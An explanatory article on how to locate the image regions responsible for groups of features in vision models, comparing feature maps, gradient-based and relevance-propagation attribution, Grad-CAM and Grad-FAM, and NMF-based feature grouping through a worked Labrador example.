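# Locating the image regions responsible for groups of features in vision models

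## What does it mean for part of an image to be responsible for a group of features?

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image as a grid of pixel values and turns it, layer by layer, into an answer such as a class name. Along the way, it computes thousands of intermediate quantities. Some increase when the image contains a floppy ear, others when it contains fur, and many follow patterns that nobody has a word for. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what trained networks compute, call these quantities features. They often want to know which part of an image was responsible for the response of a particular set of features.

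Part of an image can be "responsible" for a group of features in at least three senses. It can be the place where the features respond, the pixels that cause the response, or the pixels that push the model towards its answer through those features. These senses are easy to confuse because a heatmap over the photograph looks much the same in all three cases. One image, a Labrador with floppy ears lying on a shaggy rug, is enough to show the differences, but we first need to define some terms.

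### Inside one layer

Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the older family of vision models, run the same pattern detectors at every position in the image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) represents the output of one layer as a cube of numbers, called activations. Two axes give the position in the image, and the third gives the channel, meaning which detector produced the number. In the networks that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues analyzed in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), the fifth convolutional layer has 13 × 13 positions and 256 channels, or 43,264 activations per image.

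Each cell of the block is a neuron, which is one detector at one position. Each sheet is a channel, which is one detector at all positions, and the numbers on the sheet are the channel's feature map, or activation map. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, call the column of all channels at one position a pointwise feature vector. Columns matter because a concept may correspond to a direction, which is a list of weights, one per channel, rather than to a single channel. The direction's response at a position is the weighted sum of the values in that position's column. Computing this sum at every position gives the direction its own feature map.

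Many newer models are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a vector called a token. Arranged in the order of their patches, the tokens form the same kind of block as in a CNN, so Kim and colleagues treat a token like a column in a CNN. But the layers mix information differently. In a self-attention step, every token takes in a weighted mix of content from all the tokens, with weights that the model computes afresh for each image. After just one step, the token for a patch of rug can carry information about the ear. Many of these models also have a class token, which belongs to no patch and gathers information from the whole image.

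A feature is anything inside the model whose response we can read as a single number. Channels don't fit this definition neatly, because each one produces a grid of numbers. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, describe two ways to reduce the grid to one number, by summing its values or by taking their maximum. The sum includes the responses to both of the Labrador's ears, while the maximum includes only the stronger one. The number we choose is the scalar target, and we then explain how it depends on the image.

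### Why look at groups

Groups of channels are needed largely because networks often pack many unrelated concepts into one neuron, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) discusses under the name polysemanticity. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* describes a neuron that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) shows that one unit in DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer, responds to dogs, violins and oceans. If that unit activates over the Labrador, we can't tell from the location alone what it responded to.

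*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) lists the two usual explanations for polysemantic channels. The network may encode concepts along directions that span several channels, or it may encode more concepts than it has channels, so that their representations overlap, which is called superposition.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example with three colours and two neurons. Red gets the vector (1, 0), green gets (−1/2, √3/2) and blue gets (−1/2, −√3/2), so the vectors are evenly spaced around a circle. The first neuron's activation goes up for red and down for green and blue, and neither neuron represents a single colour. Some different colours now produce the same activations. A dark red with colour amounts (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3) both map to (1/3, 0).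 This ambiguity disappears if no more than two of the colours are ever present together, which is why sparsity, meaning that few features are active at a time, matters so much to the theory. For d neurons and n suitably spread-out feature directions, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that a simple readout recovers which features are active with high probability, provided that the active features are chosen at random and their number is at most on the order of d/log n.

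The opposite problem is that one concept can be spread over several units. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) argue that a network must use combinations of channels because it has far fewer channels than there are concepts in a complex scene. The image collection they used has labels for 1,197 concepts, while a layer like the one above has 256 channels. They found that most concepts needed several filters (their word for channels) and that one filter often served several concepts. GoogLeNet, the image classifier that *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* examines, has several detectors just for floppy ears, which seem to differ in how droopy and how long the ear is and in what surrounds it. The survey *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) calls it standard to represent a concept as a vector with a weight for each neuron or filter.

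Grouping features is also practical, because nobody can look at 43,264 heatmaps. Many channels rise and fall together, so a person loses little by viewing them as one.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address polysemanticity by replacing the units. An SAE is a small network that takes the column h at one position and computes z = ReLU(E(h − b)), where E is a matrix with many more rows than h has entries, b is a constant vector, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. A second matrix rebuilds h from z. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) describes a version in which training keeps the squared rebuilding error small while a penalty on the size of z keeps most of its entries at zero. Each entry of z is an SAE latent. It acts like an extra channel in the block because it has a value at every position, and therefore a feature map.

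An SAE reconstructs a layer's activations only approximately. When Bağcı and colleagues replaced DINOv2's activations with the output of one common type of SAE, classification accuracy fell from 84.3% to 82.2%, and about 11% of the variance in the activations was missing. A region found for an SAE latent is therefore a region for a feature of the reconstruction, not exactly of the original layer. Groups are still needed even with cleaner units, because a dog still involves an ear, a snout and fur.

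A feature group is a set of features, possibly weighted, that are explained together. How to choose them is a separate question. In the Labrador example, the group is three channels, "ear", "snout" and "fur", each with weight 1, and the scalar target is the sum of their activations over all positions. These names are for convenience, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a concept a model uses need not have a natural human description.

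### How much of the image reaches a feature

A neuron in a CNN depends on a limited window of the input, called its theoretical receptive field. The window's width can be calculated from the architecture, starting with width 1 at the neuron and working down towards the image. A layer whose detectors are k pixels wide and move in steps of s changes a width of r to s·r + (k − s), a rule that *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025) takes from Araujo and colleagues. Three layers with k = 3 and s = 1 give widths of 3, 5 and 7 pixels. With s = 2 the widths are 3, 7 and 15, and in a deep network the window soon covers the whole image.

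Most of the pixels in that window have little influence on the unit. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, define the effective receptive field as the region of pixels with a non-negligible influence on the unit. They measure influence by the partial derivative, which is how much the unit's value changes when the pixel changes slightly. The region is small because pixels near the centre of the window have more paths to the unit than pixels near the edge. In a one-dimensional network with four layers, where each unit adds up two neighbours below it, the five input pixels under the top unit reach it by 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 paths. With more layers, these numbers approach a bell curve whose width grows only with the square root of the depth, while the theoretical window grows in proportion to the depth.

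The proof relies on simplifying assumptions, such as gradients being independent of the weights, but trained networks behave in roughly the same way. Luo and colleagues found that the effective receptive field of a street-scene network grew from about 100 pixels across before training to about 150 after, compared with a theoretical receptive field of 505 × 505 pixels.

Zhou and colleagues had measured the same thing more directly. They took the images that activated a unit most strongly, made about 5,000 copies of each with a different 11 × 11 patch covered in each copy, and recorded how the activation changed. In the first pooling layer, the measured receptive field was about 18 pixels wide, compared with 19 in theory. In the last, it was 70 to 72 pixels wide, compared with 195 in theory, so it covered roughly a seventh of the theoretical area.

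These figures are averages over many images, so they can't be used to identify which pixels mattered in a particular photograph. Kim and colleagues therefore use an effective receptive field for a single image, which scores each pixel or patch by its contribution to one feature. Groups of features require such scores because the ear, snout and fur channels at one position all have the same theoretical receptive field. In a transformer, even features at different positions share the same theoretical receptive field, since one self-attention step extends it to the entire image.

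Some features may have no compact region responsible for them. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) found SAE latents in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, that range from depending on a particular patch to combining evidence from the whole image.

### Three answers for one dog

We can divide the photograph into four regions of equal size: ear, snout, flank and rug. The numbers that follow are invented, and we assume that contributions are additive.

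The ear channel responds with 4 at the ear, and the snout channel with 3 at the snout. The fur channel responds with 1 at the ear and 5 at the flank. It also responds with 5 at the rug, because a shaggy rug looks much like fur. Suppose that half of the ear channel's response comes from snout pixels, since a flap of skin next to a snout is more likely to be a dog's ear. Suppose also that the "Labrador" score rises by 0.5 for each unit of ear response, 0.6 for each unit of snout response and 0.1 for each unit of fur response. Snout pixels then add 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 to the score through the snout channel and 2 × 0.5 = 1 through the ear channel, for a total of 2.8.

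| Region | Where the group fires | Which pixels make it fire | Which pixels support "Labrador" through the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | 5 | 3 | 1.1 |
| Snout | 3 | 5 | 2.8 |
| Flank | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Rug | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |

The snout ranks last when regions are ordered by how strongly the group fires on them, but first when they are ordered by how much they support the model's answer. The rug does activate the group, though it contributes little to the answer.

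It is easiest to find where the group fires, because one only has to lay the feature maps over the image, but location is also the weakest evidence about what the features mean. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) points out that features with different meanings, such as a texture and a colour, often fire in the same locations, so a map that covers an animal's flank fits "fur" and "golden" equally well. Han and colleagues show that in transformers a feature can even fire far from the part of the image that activates it.

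Finding the pixels that make the group fire requires an attribution map, which scores each pixel or patch by its contribution to the scalar target. The map does not depend on anything the model computes after the group. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026), which studies a DNA model rather than a vision model, calls this an activation-seeded map and uses it to find what a unit detects regardless of class.

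To measure support through the group, one starts from the model's output instead. Concept Relevance Propagation, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, passes the class score backwards through the network and blocks every channel outside the chosen set. This produces a heatmap over the pixels, called a conditional heatmap. In their dog example, "fur" counted for more than "eye", so fur does not always get the low weight it has above. They also find that a channel's relevance to the answer does not strictly follow its activation, because relevance depends on what later layers do with the channel. The same group in the same photograph can therefore have different conditional heatmaps for "Labrador" and "golden retriever". Scores can also be negative where the group counts against the class.

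The pixels that activate a group of features show what the group responds to, but auditing a particular answer requires the conditional heatmap.

The usual measure of agreement between two regions is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions that do not overlap. Attribution maps give graded scores, so they need a cut-off before IoU can be computed. With a cut-off of at least 5 in the first two columns of the table and at least 1 in the last, the group fires at the ear, flank and rug, while the pixels that make it fire are in the snout, flank and rug. These two sets share two of four regions, so their IoU is 0.5. The ear and snout support "Labrador", and that set has an IoU of 0.25 with each of the others.

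The IoU depends heavily on the cut-off. Lowering the last cut-off to 0.5 lets all four regions pass, which raises that IoU from 0.25 to 0.75 although the model has not changed. Fong and Vedaldi set each filter's cut-off so that only 0.5% of its activations, over all images and positions, exceed it. They compute IoU both for each image and pooled over a whole set, where pooling divides the sum of the overlaps by the sum of the unions. If a small, distant dog gives 8 shared patches out of 24 and a close-up gives 90 out of 100, the average IoU of the two images is 0.62. The pooled IoU is 98/124, or 0.79, because the close-up contributes more patches.

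## How is the region behind one feature found?

The quickest way to find the region behind a feature is to look at where its feature map is highest. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) turned this into a standard procedure for labelling the channels of a CNN. Finding the region this way takes a single forward pass (one run of the network from the pixels upwards), which produces the feature maps of all the channels at once.

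A feature map is much smaller than the photograph, so Network Dissection first enlarges it. It places each value at the centre of its receptive field and fills in the pixels between by bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four nearest values. The pixels where the enlarged map reaches a cut-off form the channel's mask. The cut-off is set so that only 0.5% of the channel's values across all images exceed it, a rule Fong and Vedaldi later used. In a layer with 13 × 13 positions, that is less than one position per image on average, so many photographs get no mask.

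To name a channel, Bau and colleagues compare its masks with regions that people have outlined and labelled. They count the channel as a detector for a concept if the pooled IoU exceeds 0.04. This is a loose standard, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their area. A channel can therefore be labelled "dog" even if its masks outline dogs poorly. The masks also look more precise than they are, because their smooth edges come from interpolating a 13 × 13 grid.

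More importantly, the mask leaves out some of the pixels that cause the response. We assumed earlier that half of the Labrador's ear response came from snout pixels, but the ear channel's mask would cover only the ear. Han and colleagues describe a similar case in a real model, CLIP, where a "roaring face" feature needs eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth.

### Following the response back to the pixels

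To find the causes of a feature's activation, we need an attribution map with that activation as the scalar target. Kim and colleagues define such a map in general terms, without specifying how to compute the scores. Researchers designed most methods to explain class scores, but the mathematics rarely requires the target to be a class score. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) note that their target could be any differentiable activation, meaning any number inside the network whose response to small changes we can calculate.

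Let z be the activation of the chosen feature and xᵢ the i-th input value. (A colour image has three values per pixel.) The plain gradient gives each input value the score

∂z/∂xᵢ

which is the same partial derivative that Luo and colleagues used to measure a pixel's influence on a unit. A backward pass computes all these derivatives together by working down from the feature to the pixels. Layers above the feature play no part. *Saliency Maps*, a textbook chapter on these methods, credits the idea to Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, who applied it to class scores.

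The gradient measures sensitivity, which is not the same as contribution. Suppose that z = 2x₁ + 3x₂ and the image has x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 0. The gradients are 2 and 3, so the second value gets the higher score, although all of z = 10 came from the first. Gradient times input fixes this by using

xᵢ · ∂z/∂xᵢ

The scores are now 10 and 0. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call this product a reasonable starting point because people already check linear models by multiplying coefficients by values. But an input value of 0 always scores 0. Depending on how the software scales its images, 0 may mean black or medium grey. If it means black, a channel that detects black noses may well depend on the pixels that score 0.

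Both scores are noisy because the gradient is noisy. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The network's "barbell" score changes slowly from frame to frame, while its gradient changes abruptly. The usual remedy is SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from many copies of the image, each with random noise added. *Saliency Maps* gives 50 as the recommended number of noisy copies, with little gain from using more.

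A blog post, *Interpretable Emotional Intelligence (Pt. 2)*, applies this to a single SAE latent in SigLIP, another model that matches images with text. For each noisy copy, its code computes the gradient of the latent with respect to the pixels, takes absolute values and averages them over the three colours. It then averages over the copies. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents random positive and negative fluctuations from cancelling, so they leave a background haze. It also removes the distinction between pixels that raise the latent and pixels that lower it.

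### When the gradient is zero

The gradient can also be close to zero over a region that caused the feature to respond. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2, the gradient and gradient times input are both 0, even though x is the only input that could have raised f from 0 to 1. A feature that responds fully to half an ear could likewise have a gradient close to zero over the ear.

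A related problem occurs when the ReLU sets an SAE latent to zero. The latent's gradient is then zero for every pixel, so the map is blank. Finding out what kept the latent inactive requires using its value before the ReLU as the scalar target.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, deals with flat stretches by adding up gradients along a path. The path starts at a baseline image x′, often a black one, and brightens it in a straight line to the actual image x. The score is

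(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂z(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

where t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The integral is therefore 0.5, and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in f.

The exact scores add up to z(x) − z(x′), a property called completeness. A computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at a number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of z(x) − z(x′), and they recommend checking the total each time.

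The baseline must be chosen carefully when the target is a feature. For a class score, a black image is a natural choice because the network detects no object in it, so the score is near zero. But a channel that detects dark, smooth surfaces may respond strongly to a black image. The map would then show how each pixel contributes to the difference between the channel's responses to the photograph and the baseline, and that difference could be negative. As with class scores, pixels that match the baseline get a score of zero in the map.

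It is also unclear what division of credit would be fair. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value along the entire path and so sets the output. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over the possible orders of switching the inputs on, gives each input half. They admit that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective. If an ear channel responds only as strongly as the weaker of its two kinds of evidence, the ear flap and the snout beside it, two mathematically sound maps could disagree about whether the flap matters at all.

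### Dividing the activation layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs neither a baseline image nor repeated passes. It starts at the feature with an amount of "relevance" equal to the feature's activation. It divides this amount among the neurons in the layer below, then divides their shares among the neurons below them, and so on down to the pixels. The basic rule is

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ) · Rₖ

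Here aⱼ is the activation of the lower neuron j, wⱼₖ is the weight connecting it to the upper neuron k, and Rₖ is the relevance already assigned to k. The fraction is neuron j's share of the total input to k.

Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 because one lower neuron contributes 6 and another contributes −2. The basic rule passes down 6 and −2. Samek and colleagues also describe a variant, LRP-γ, which favours positive contributions by replacing each positive weight w with w + γw. With γ = 1, the contributions become 12 and −2, which the rule scales to add up to 4, so the neurons receive 4.8 and −0.8. Both rules pass down a total of 4, so if the network has no bias terms (constants added to a neuron's input), the pixel scores add up to the feature's activation, much as integrated gradients add up to a difference from the baseline.

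A third variant deals with contributions that nearly cancel, which would make the denominator tiny and the shares enormous. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) gives the rule as

Rⱼ = Σₖ aⱼwⱼₖ / (sₖ + ε · sign(sₖ)) · Rₖ

where sₖ is the total input to neuron k, including any bias, and ε is a small constant, 0.001 in that work. The constant absorbs a little of the relevance at each step.

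Users often apply different LRP rules to different layers, so two people can get different maps for the same feature. A deeper objection, from Sundararajan and colleagues, is that LRP can give different scores for two networks that have the same output for every input. Their example is a pair of small networks, one of which subtracts 1 before a ReLU and the other after it. Integrated gradients gives the same scores for both, because it depends only on the function from input to target and not on how the network computes it. The objection also applies to features, where the function runs from the pixels to the feature.

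LRP also requires a rule for every type of layer, and the attention layers of transformers need their own rules. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which reduces this work. Libraries such as PyTorch already record every operation in the forward pass to compute gradients, and DynamicLRP sends relevance back along that record.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at a convolutional layer, usually the last one, and builds its heatmap from the feature maps there. For a layer with P positions, let Aₖ(p) be the value of channel k at position p. Each channel gets a single weight, its average gradient:

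αₖ = (1/P) Σₚ ∂z/∂Aₖ(p)

The map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

L(p) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ(p))

In this example, a layer has two channels, A₁ and A₂, each with 2 × 2 positions. A₁ is 4 at the top left and 0 elsewhere. A₂ is 2 at both bottom positions and 0 elsewhere. The average gradients are 0.5 for A₁ and −0.25 for A₂.

| Position | A₁ | A₂ | 0.5 · A₁ − 0.25 · A₂ | After ReLU |
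|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |

The final map highlights only the top left. Selvaraju and colleagues include the ReLU because they want evidence for the chosen class, and they found that without it the maps sometimes spread to other objects. When the map is for a feature, the ReLU hides the bottom half of the image, where the weighted sum is negative. The map before clipping is therefore more useful for explaining why a response was weak.

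Averaging the gradient can also mislead. The weight of 0.5 for A₁ might be the average of gradients of 0, 2, 0 and 0, where the first 0 belongs to the top-left cell, the only active one in A₁. Slightly changing that cell would then have no effect on the target, yet the map would still show a 2 there. This matters most when the target is a neuron at a single position. A neuron over the Labrador's left ear depends mainly on nearby cells, but Grad-CAM gives each channel one weight for the whole image, so the map may highlight the right ear too.

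It is also hard to choose a layer for Grad-CAM. Suppose the target is the sum of one channel over all positions, and we apply Grad-CAM to that channel's own layer. The gradient is 1 everywhere in that channel and 0 in all the others, so the map is the channel's feature map with negative values set to zero. We have to use an earlier layer to learn anything new. But Selvaraju and colleagues found, for class scores, that the maps get worse at earlier layers, whose channels respond to smaller and less meaningful patterns. Grad-CAM is therefore better suited to features near the output than to those in the middle of a network.

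### Detail, noise and cost

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual trade-off for class scores, in which pixel gradients are detailed but noisy, while Grad-CAM is coarse but more closely tied to the class. On the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, the Grad-CAM map has 14 × 14 cells, so each cell spans 16 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide. This is fine enough to separate an ear from a tail, but perhaps not from the fur around it.

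The methods can also highlight different objects in the same image. *Saliency Maps* shows a photograph of a dog beside a book, which the network VGG-16 classified as a greyhound. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad both highlighted the dog and some areas around the book, whereas Grad-CAM highlighted only the book. These maps were computed for a class score rather than a single feature, and nobody knows which map was right.

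The costs below are for one feature in one image, counting each run through the network as a pass.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged feature map | 1 | 0 | Grid of the feature's layer |
| Gradient, or gradient times input | 1 | 1 | Pixels |
| SmoothGrad | About 50 | About 50 | Pixels |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 | 20 to 300 | Pixels |
| LRP | 1 | 1, with modified rules | Pixels |
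| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1, stopping early | Grid of the chosen layer |

Samek and colleagues timed some of these methods on VGG-16, again with class scores as targets. LRP produced 204 maps per second, and integrated gradients produced 5.8 with 25 evaluations per map. Covering one patch at a time and measuring the effect, as Zhou and colleagues did for single units, produced 2.4.

Each feature needs its own backward pass, so the difference in time grows with the number of features. At these speeds, mapping all 256 channels of a layer for one photograph would take a little over a second with LRP and about 44 seconds with integrated gradients. Even so, *FAME* (2026) describes an earlier face-recognition method that runs a separate backward pass for every number in a face's embedding, the list of values the network uses to compare faces.

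### Grad-FAM

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, adapts Grad-CAM to SAE latents under the name Grad-FAM, short for Gradient-weighted Feature Activation Mapping. The change is small. The latent's activation replaces the class score as z, and an absolute value replaces the ReLU:

L(p) = |Σₖ αₖAₖ(p)|

The weights αₖ are average gradients, as before. The forward pass has to continue from the vision model into the SAE's encoder so the backward pass can start at the latent. *SALVE* uses the absolute value because its latents can be negative as well as positive, unlike those of an SAE with a ReLU.

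Flovik's main experiments use ResNet-18, a CNN that averages each of its last 512 feature maps into one number before classifying the image. The SAE takes these 512 averages as input, and its encoder is linear. That makes it possible to work out exactly what Grad-FAM computes. If wₖ is the encoder's weight for channel k and b is a constant, the latent is

z = b + Σₖ wₖ · (1/P) Σₚ Aₖ(p)

Changing Aₖ(p) by a small amount changes z by wₖ/P times that amount, whatever the position and whatever the image. The average gradient is therefore also wₖ/P, and the map is

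L(p) = (1/P) · |Σₖ wₖAₖ(p)|

The factor 1/P disappears when the software rescales the map for display. So Grad-FAM reduces to weighting the feature maps by the encoder's weights if those maps come from the layer directly before the averaging. Flovik refers only to a "target layer". If that layer were earlier, convolutions and ReLUs would lie between it and the averaging, and the gradients would vary with position and image.

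Selvaraju and colleagues prove the corresponding result for class scores. In a network that averages its last feature maps and passes the averages straight to a linear classifier, Grad-CAM gives the same map as Class Activation Mapping (CAM), an older method that uses the classifier's weights directly.

In this case, Grad-FAM doesn't need a backward pass. It is the feature map of the encoder's direction with the signs removed. Before the signs are removed, the map splits the latent's activation exactly among the positions of the last layer, apart from the constant b. But it doesn't trace the activation at those positions back to the pixels that caused it, so the regions it highlights are where the latent fires, much like a mask from *Network Dissection*.

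In the two-channel example, taking the absolute value hides which regions lower the latent. Dividing the encoder weights, 2 and −1, by the four positions gives the same αₖ values of 0.5 and −0.25. Both feature maps have an average of 1, so with b = 0 the latent is 2 − 1 = 1. The signed map has 2 at the top left and −0.5 in each bottom cell, which also adds up to 1. Grad-FAM displays 2, 0.5 and 0.5, so the bottom of the image appears to support the latent when it lowers it. Showing positive and negative values in different colours would avoid this.

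For a vision transformer, Flovik trains the SAE on the class token after the last block. Grad-FAM then discards the class token from the target layer and arranges the patch tokens in a grid. The simple reduction no longer applies, because attention rather than an average carries information from the patches to the class token. The patch tokens output by the last block come too late to affect the class token, so the maps must come from an earlier layer. There, the gradient can differ greatly from patch to patch, and averaging it discards much of the information about which patches influenced the class token.

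Flovik's examples are still suggestive. In a photograph of a golf ball, the map for the strongest latent covers the whole ball, the map for a second latent highlights its surface texture, and the maps for two more highlight parts of the golf club. Another photograph contains both a church and a golf ball, and ResNet-18 classifies it as a church. Grad-CAM for the class score mainly highlights the tower. Grad-FAM highlights a similar region for the strongest latent, but for another latent it highlights the golf ball, which the class map largely misses. For the transformer, the maps highlight a church building and an English springer spaniel.

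This evidence is a few pictures, with no localisation score such as the IoU between the highlighted regions and hand-drawn outlines. Flovik does report numbers for a different experiment, which edits the classifier's weights to suppress the "church" latent. The edit changed the answer for the mixed photograph to "golf ball" and reduced accuracy on test images of churches to nearly zero. This is good evidence that the classifier relies on the latent, but the edit doesn't use the heatmap, so the result would have been the same wherever the heatmap pointed.

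## Which neurons or features should be treated as a group?

Someone has to choose the target of an attribution map before it can be computed. We grouped the Labrador's ear, snout and fur channels because their names suggested a dog, but real channels have no names. The choice also affects the highlighted region, since a group that includes fur will highlight the rug. *Net2Vec* learns a weight for each channel, but this requires enough images in which people have outlined the concept. Most grouping methods don't need such outlines.

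### Factoring one image

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* forms groups by matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers by the product of two smaller ones. The first step is to flatten the block of activations into a table A, with a row for each position and a column for each channel. With the invented numbers from before and one position per region, the Labrador's table is:

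| Position | Ear channel | Snout channel | Fur channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Snout | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Flank | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Rug | 0 | 0 | 5 |

We then pick a number of groups, k, and look for two tables without negative entries whose product comes as close as possible to A:

A ≈ HW

This is non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). H has a row for each position and a column for each group. A column of H gives the group's strength at every position, so it shows the group's region when arranged back on the image grid. The matching row of W gives each channel's weight in the group.

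With k = 2, the best solution has one group at the ear, mostly from the ear channel, and one over the flank and the rug, from the fur channel. The snout is in neither group because its response is the weakest, so leaving it out adds only 3² = 9 to the squared error. No value of k will separate the flank from the rug, because their rows are identical.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is an older way to factor a table, but it allows negative entries, so one component can cancel another, which makes each hard to interpret alone. According to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) represents the activations less efficiently than a factorisation that allows negative entries, but its groups seem more independent and more meaningful. The review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) mentions a comparison of NMF, PCA and k-means clustering in which NMF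 found the most interpretable concepts.

The code for these groups comes with Lucid, a library for visualising networks. Its example splits a GoogLeNet layer into six groups for a photograph of a dog and a cat. It roughly estimates each group's effect on a class by multiplying the group's part of the activations by the gradient of the class score and adding up the results. By this estimate, two groups each add about 3.75 to the "Labrador retriever" score and slightly lower the "tiger cat" score. Another adds 1.18 to "tiger cat" and takes 0.53 off "Labrador retriever", and one group lowers both scores.

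These groups apply to only one image. A column of H refers to positions in this photograph, so it has no meaning for another image. The channel mixes in W could in principle be reused, but they depend on what the photograph contains. If the dog were standing on grass, for example, the factorisation would have different things to separate. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* therefore calculates new groups for every image.

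The table can also contain gradients or attributions. Factoring activations shows what the network detected, factoring gradients shows what would change its behaviour, and factoring attributions (here, activation times gradient) shows what caused its present behaviour. We assumed that each unit of ear, snout and fur response raises the "Labrador" score by 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 respectively. The attributions are then 2 for the ear channel at the ear, 1.8 for the snout channel at the snout, and at most 0.5 for the fur channel anywhere. With k = 2, the groups are now the ear and the snout, and the flank and rug almost disappear. The gradients in this example are the same at every position, so factoring them gives one group that covers the whole image evenly. In a real network, gradients and attributions can also be negative, so plain NMF must be adjusted to handle them.

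### Factoring many images

In *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018) use the same channel mixes for a whole set of images. They stack the flattened tables of all the images and apply NMF to the result. Each row of W is one of these shared mixes, and each column of H splits into one heatmap per image. The same group might then highlight the head of every elephant in the set. They enlarge the heatmaps the way Bau and colleagues enlarge feature maps.

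The number of groups determines how finely the method divides an object. For photographs of a gymnast, a single group covered most of the body. Two groups separated the midsection from the limbs, three also separated the arms from the legs, and a fourth group covered the beam. For some image sets, a single group could cover the background instead of the main object.

Collins and colleagues tested the regions by comparing them with outlines of object parts. For photographs of cows with k = 3, the IoU was 41% for the head, 59% for the neck and torso, and 22% for the legs. A model trained on outlined parts reached 42%, 61% and 31%. The NMF groups come close without that training, although a person still had to name them by looking at five of about 140 images. On a smaller collection, the match with labelled parts was usually best with three to five groups. That range depends partly on how finely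 people drew the outlines. For motorbikes, two groups split the wheel into top and bottom, but people had outlined the wheel as a single part, so a finer grouping could get a lower score without being wrong.

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) factors image crops instead of positions. It collects the images the model assigns to a class, including its mistakes, and cuts random crops from them. It then enlarges each crop to the model's input size and averages each channel's activations over the crop. NMF of these averages gives a "concept bank" of channel mixes for the class. For "chain saw", the mixes appeared to correspond to the engine, the blade, heads, vegetation, jeans and tree trunks.

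CRAFT can reuse the bank on a new image. Given the image's averaged activations a, it keeps the channel mixes fixed and finds the non-negative coefficients u that best rebuild a. These coefficients measure how strongly each group is present but not where, because averaging removed the positions. To find the region, CRAFT computes an attribution map with one coefficient as the scalar target. The coefficients come from a search and have no simple formula, but their derivatives follow from the conditions that the best solution satisfies. The resulting map is meant to show which pixels make the group respond, while the heatmaps of Collins and colleagues show where it responds.

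Because the coefficients are fitted together, each group's coefficient depends on the other groups. Suppose one group has the channel mix (1, 0) and another has (1, 1). Activations of (2, 1) give both groups a coefficient of 1. If the second channel rises to 2, the coefficients become 0 and 2. Pixels that excite the second channel therefore lower the first group's coefficient, even though that channel isn't part of the group.

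CRAFT can also split a group that makes no sense to a person. It takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for that group and factors their activations at an earlier layer, where the network may not yet have merged the concepts. In one test, 37 people who were not machine-learning experts tried to pick the odd one out of five crops. They were right 61% of the time for the original groups and 67% for the subgroups. Experts improved from 70% to 75%, which could be chance. The test measured whether the crops in a group belong together, not whether the attribution maps are accurate.

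### Clustering channels that respond alike

Clustering puts each channel in exactly one group. Collins and colleagues describe an earlier method by Le, Yu and others, which records each channel's maximum response in an image and applies k-means clustering to those maxima. K-means starts with k centres, assigns each item to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats. The aim was to gather the most active channels into one cluster and combine them into a single heatmap. Group-CAM also combines groups of channels, but it belongs with the methods for computing a map.

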